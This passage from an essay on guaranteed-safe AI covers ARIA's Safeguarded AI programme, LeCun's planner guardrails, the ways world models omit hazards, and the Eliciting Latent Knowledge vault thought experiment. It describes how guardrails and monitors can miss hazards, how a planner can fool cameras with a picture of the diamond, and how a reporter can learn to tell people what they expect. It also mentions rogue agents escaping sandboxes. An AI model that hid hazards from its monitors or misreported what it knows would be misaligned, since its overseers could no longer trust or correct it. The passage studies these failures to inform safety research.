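| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Readers of the specification |

The latent models in the earlier experiments are at level 1. Level 5 suits properties of the machine itself. For example, an engineer might prove that a controller never outputs a speed command above one metre per second, whatever its sensor readings. That proof needs no model of the surroundings, but it doesn't show that one metre per second is safe.

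Level 4 requires a sound abstraction, which is a simplified model that allows for everything the detailed system can do. In the cart example, the simplified state "cart at the start" covers both a clear track and one with a crate of glass on it. A sound model must therefore predict that "drive" may leave the glass whole or crushed, so the verifier would reject the action.

Now suppose the model records only the cart's position. It can still be sound, but the engineer can't write the requirement that the glass stay whole, because the model has no variable for the glass. Trying to write the requirement therefore reveals the omission, whereas a latent classifier returns a score whether or not its input contains the hazard. This advantage applies only to outcomes that someone tries to specify, and a missing cause is harder to notice. If the model has a variable for the glass but none for the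 crate, it may predict that the glass always stays whole. The verifier can then prove that the model meets the requirement, even though the real cart crushes the glass.

### What Safeguarded AI now funds

The main public programme for this approach is Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The programme has a budget of £59 million and has run since mid-2024. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 thesis for the programme, says the original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

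In November 2025 the programme cancelled a planned phase to develop specialized AI that would use its tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models would probably soon gain many of the same abilities. ARIA moved that phase's £18 million to the tools, which help people and AI agents write formal models and check proofs about them. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

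ARIA also dropped a second round of funding for physical applications, but first-round projects continue to their scheduled end. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight new cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million and test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Software is a good place to start because a formal model can represent a program's state exactly, without an encoder. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American programme whose verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But hazards can still be missing from the model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs about the software could all be correct, because those properties were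 not in the model.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust in the results will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions. People will have to audit these, and the programme funds tools meant to help them find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Its theory teams, listed in ARIA's *Funded projects*, work on languages for models that soundly overestimate what a system might do. Ammann's thesis still includes controllers for physical systems, to follow once the tools mature. But the programme's current main demonstrations won't show whether anyone can build such a model for a robot that sees through a camera.

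### Guardrails inside the planner

LeCun proposed his architecture in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. LeCun (2023) describes its parts in slides for a talk at MIT. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts future states, a cost module computes "discomfort", and an actor searches for the action sequence with the lowest cost. A configurator adjusts the other modules to the task. The perception module corresponds to the encoder, and the actor corresponds to the planner.

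In a simple form, the planner minimizes

*J* = *C*(*ẑ*<sub>*T*</sub>) + Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *G*(*ẑ*<sub>*t*</sub>)

where *C* measures how far the predicted final state is from completing the task, and *G* is the guardrail cost of each predicted state along the way. The designer fixes *G*, and training can't change it.

LeCun argues that such a system would be safe by construction, because it can act only by optimizing its objectives, which include the guardrails. A language model instead learns from examples which requests to refuse, and an unusual prompt may get around that training. In *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's report on a conference session, LeCun compares making AI safe to making aircraft safe through careful engineering and regulation.

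In August 2025, LeCun restated the idea in a post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. He wrote that AI systems should be able to act only towards objectives that people give them, "subject to guardrails". The two broadest guardrails would be subservience to humans and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* also lists simpler ones from the post, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near them, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

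LeCun, who now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, repeated in October 2026 that safety is an engineering problem. He discussed recent incidents with rogue AI agents in an interview covered in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). According to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), he blamed the incidents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain such agents. At an event in Seoul on 12 October, he said that better system architecture and safety engineering could control these risks, as the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026).

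Engineers can detect a leaky sandbox by checking whether an agent got out. It is harder to detect that a guardrail lacks information about a hazard, because the guardrail relies on the same predicted latent states as the planner.

### A kitchen robot with a knife

Suppose a kitchen robot can finish its task sooner by swinging its arm quickly, which lowers the task cost by 3. A guardrail adds a cost of 100 if the robot swings a knife within reach of a person. The designer can write this rule in one line, but the latent state has no entry called "person", so a learned detector has to estimate whether someone is within reach. The rule is fixed and readable, but it depends on this detector and on the encoder that produces the latent state, and neither of them is fixed or readable.

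Now suppose the encoder drops people who stand still in the background, because they seldom affect the robot's work. Someone is within reach in 2% of the logged scenes that share the resulting latent state. Like the cart's classifier, the detector can at best return 0.02, so the expected guardrail cost is 0.02 × 100 = 2. This is less than the 3 that the swing saves, so the robot swings the knife even when someone is within reach. If the designer raises the penalty to 1,000, the expected cost becomes 20 and the robot never swings in these scenes, even when nobody is within reach. As with the thresholds of a safety filter, no penalty gives the right answer in both cases.

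Wang and colleagues warn that when components share a representation, one fault can affect several of them at once, which is called common-mode failure. Here, the representation omits the person, so neither the plan nor the safety check accounts for them. A guardrail with its own encoder, like the safety encoder in the maze, would avoid this failure.

A fixed guardrail can also fail if the encoder keeps learning. A detector trained on earlier latent states may misclassify later ones, because the same latent values can come to represent different situations. The designer then has to freeze the encoder or retrain the detector, and a retrained detector needs a new safety check.

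*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that LeCun mentions cost terms for safety guardrails in his 2022 paper but doesn't specify them or explain how the configurator would learn to adjust them. If the configurator could lower a guardrail's weight for the sake of a task, keeping the guardrail's formula fixed would offer little protection.

No one yet knows how to write the rule for empathy or subservience. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* considers an approach in which people rate videos of the robot's behaviour and a network learns to predict their ratings. The planner would then search for situations that this fixed network rates highly, including ones unlike anything in the videos. Such a search tends to find situations that the network rates too highly, as happened with the adversarial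 plans.

The simpler rules are more promising because engineers can test them. For example, they can compare the guardrail costs with and without a person near the robot, much as Mootz and colleagues compared maze scenes with the block in different places. Such tests would support LeCun's comparison with aircraft, at least for hazards that engineers think to test.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

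Dickson (2024) raises a more basic objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof is about symbols, and a model of the physical world is only an approximation, so a proof can't strongly guarantee what an AI will do in the world. At best, it can guarantee how an approximation will behave over a short time.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this, noting that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure. They also give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model.

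Their first reply is that the guarantee can take the model's own unreliability into account. If a plan is safe in the model, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, the plan is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For *ε* = 0.001, this is about 90% after 100 steps but 37% after 1,000. Finding *ε* is difficult because it has to hold for the plans that the AI proposes, and a planner tends to choose plans for which the model's predictions are wrong.

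Their second reply is that an AI would have to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious danger, and if it can do that, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This is a reasonable argument that such a model could exist, but it might exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can read. A guarantee also demands more of a model than an attack does, because it has to cover every way of causing harm and not just one that works.

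The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is convincing for models with readable variables, but a black-box simulator leaves the assumptions as hidden as they would be without a world model.

One practical way to limit the problem is to choose a narrow task. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof needs no model of the human body, and any biologist can check the list. But a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list would pass the check.

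The model can also be made conservative. Nobody can predict exactly how a person will move, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the model specify a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier check every one. Suppose a person might walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot takes one second to stop and travels half a metre while braking. The person can come 2 metres closer in that second, so the robot has to start braking at least 2.5 metres away. This protects the person without predicting where they will go, provided the model represents that a person is there, but it also prevents the robot from passing anyone in a narrow corridor.

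Readable models make omissions easier to find. An expert reading a list of variables can notice that temperature is missing, but nobody can see this in a list of latent numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, which people could then inspect. They name predictive accuracy as one of the main challenges. Size may be another, because an auditor may still miss an omission in a very long program, even if every page is readable.

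Finally, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup if they differ. Like the monitors described earlier, it can't detect a hazard that leaves its observations unchanged. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI only for a limited time. The verifier then has less of the future to cover, and the system switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

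### A vault whose cameras show a diamond

The problem is hardest when the AI's own actions hide the hazard. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes such a case. An imaginary SmartVault protects a diamond with cameras and many mechanical devices. It is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates it. A predictor learns what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

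Most plans that produce good footage keep the diamond safe, but a plan can also produce good footage by putting a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The footage then looks the same whether the diamond is there or a thief has taken it. The planner can choose such a plan without any intention to deceive, because it ranks plans by their predicted footage.

Two different faults could lie behind a false report that the diamond is safe.

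In the first case, the predictor doesn't represent whether the diamond is still there. If nobody ever looks behind the picture, the diamond's fate doesn't affect any later footage, so the predictor can drop this information without making any errors. The states with and without the diamond are then merged, and separating them requires more information, as the infrared camera provided for the pan of wax. A scale under the diamond could provide it, if training requires the latent state to keep the reading.

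In the second case, the predictor's latent state contains information about whether the diamond is still there, but its output does not. Suppose the training footage includes later inspections in which someone removes the picture. To predict what the camera will show then, the predictor has to keep track of the diamond. But it outputs only footage, and the footage before the inspection shows a diamond either way. Another sensor might help, but reading the latent state is the more direct remedy.

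An experimenter could in principle distinguish the two faults with a pair of scenes like those in the maze, where the picture is in place both times but the diamond is present only once. If the latent states are identical, they don't record whether the diamond is there. If they differ, the difference may represent the diamond, and the experimenter could train a probe to read it. The experimenter must be able to stage the deception and know whether the diamond is actually there.

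### Training a model to report what it holds

Christiano and colleagues concentrate on the second fault. They imagine a reporter, a network that receives the predictor's latent state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train it on cases they have judged themselves. This training could produce either a direct translator, which answers from what the latent state contains about the diamond, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the footage would answer.

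| Situation | Footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, clear camera | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond gone, clear camera | Empty stand | No | No |
| Diamond present, picture in front | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond gone, picture in front | Diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row. If the training examples leave out such cases, both reporters fit the data perfectly, so the data do not favour the translator. Including such cases can make training favour the simulator, because people may label them wrongly. If people label 1,000 examples from the footage and it misleads them in 10, the simulator matches every label while the translator disagrees with 10. More labels of the same kind would strengthen the preference for the simulator.

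Developers could collect correct labels for cases in which the footage is misleading, by staging them or inspecting the vault afterwards. This could work for a picture placed in front of a camera, but the thought experiment is about an AI whose methods people don't understand well enough to stage, or to recognize even on inspection. Christiano and colleagues consider other ways to favour the translator, such as preferring simpler or faster reporters, and for each they describe a case in which training could still produce the simulator.

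Adding sensors has a similar limit. If the planner also has to produce good readings from a scale, it may find actions that put a weight in the diamond's place. Each sensor rules out some deceptions, which may be enough to stop an ordinary thief, but a sufficiently capable planner could look for plans that produce good readings on every sensor.

The SmartVault is a thought experiment, so it can't show how often real models would represent a fact without reporting it. But Dalrymple and colleagues encounter the same difficulty with specifications. A specification could require that an AI never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, which would avoid the need for a detailed model of every kind of harm. They note that verifying this requires a reliable way to extract the AI's beliefs, which is difficult for a black-box model.

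In the vault example, guaranteed safe AI would need a readable variable for the diamond's location and a model of every way that location could change. A verifier could then reject the picture plan if it let a thief reach the diamond, however good the footage looked. If the world model were a black-box simulator that predicted only footage, the specification could refer only to footage, and the plan would pass. LeCun's planner could use the latent state, but its guardrail would need a detector for a missing diamond. If people labeled the detector's training data from the footage, the detector could learn to predict their judgment instead of the diamond's location, and the guardrail would then approve the picture plan.
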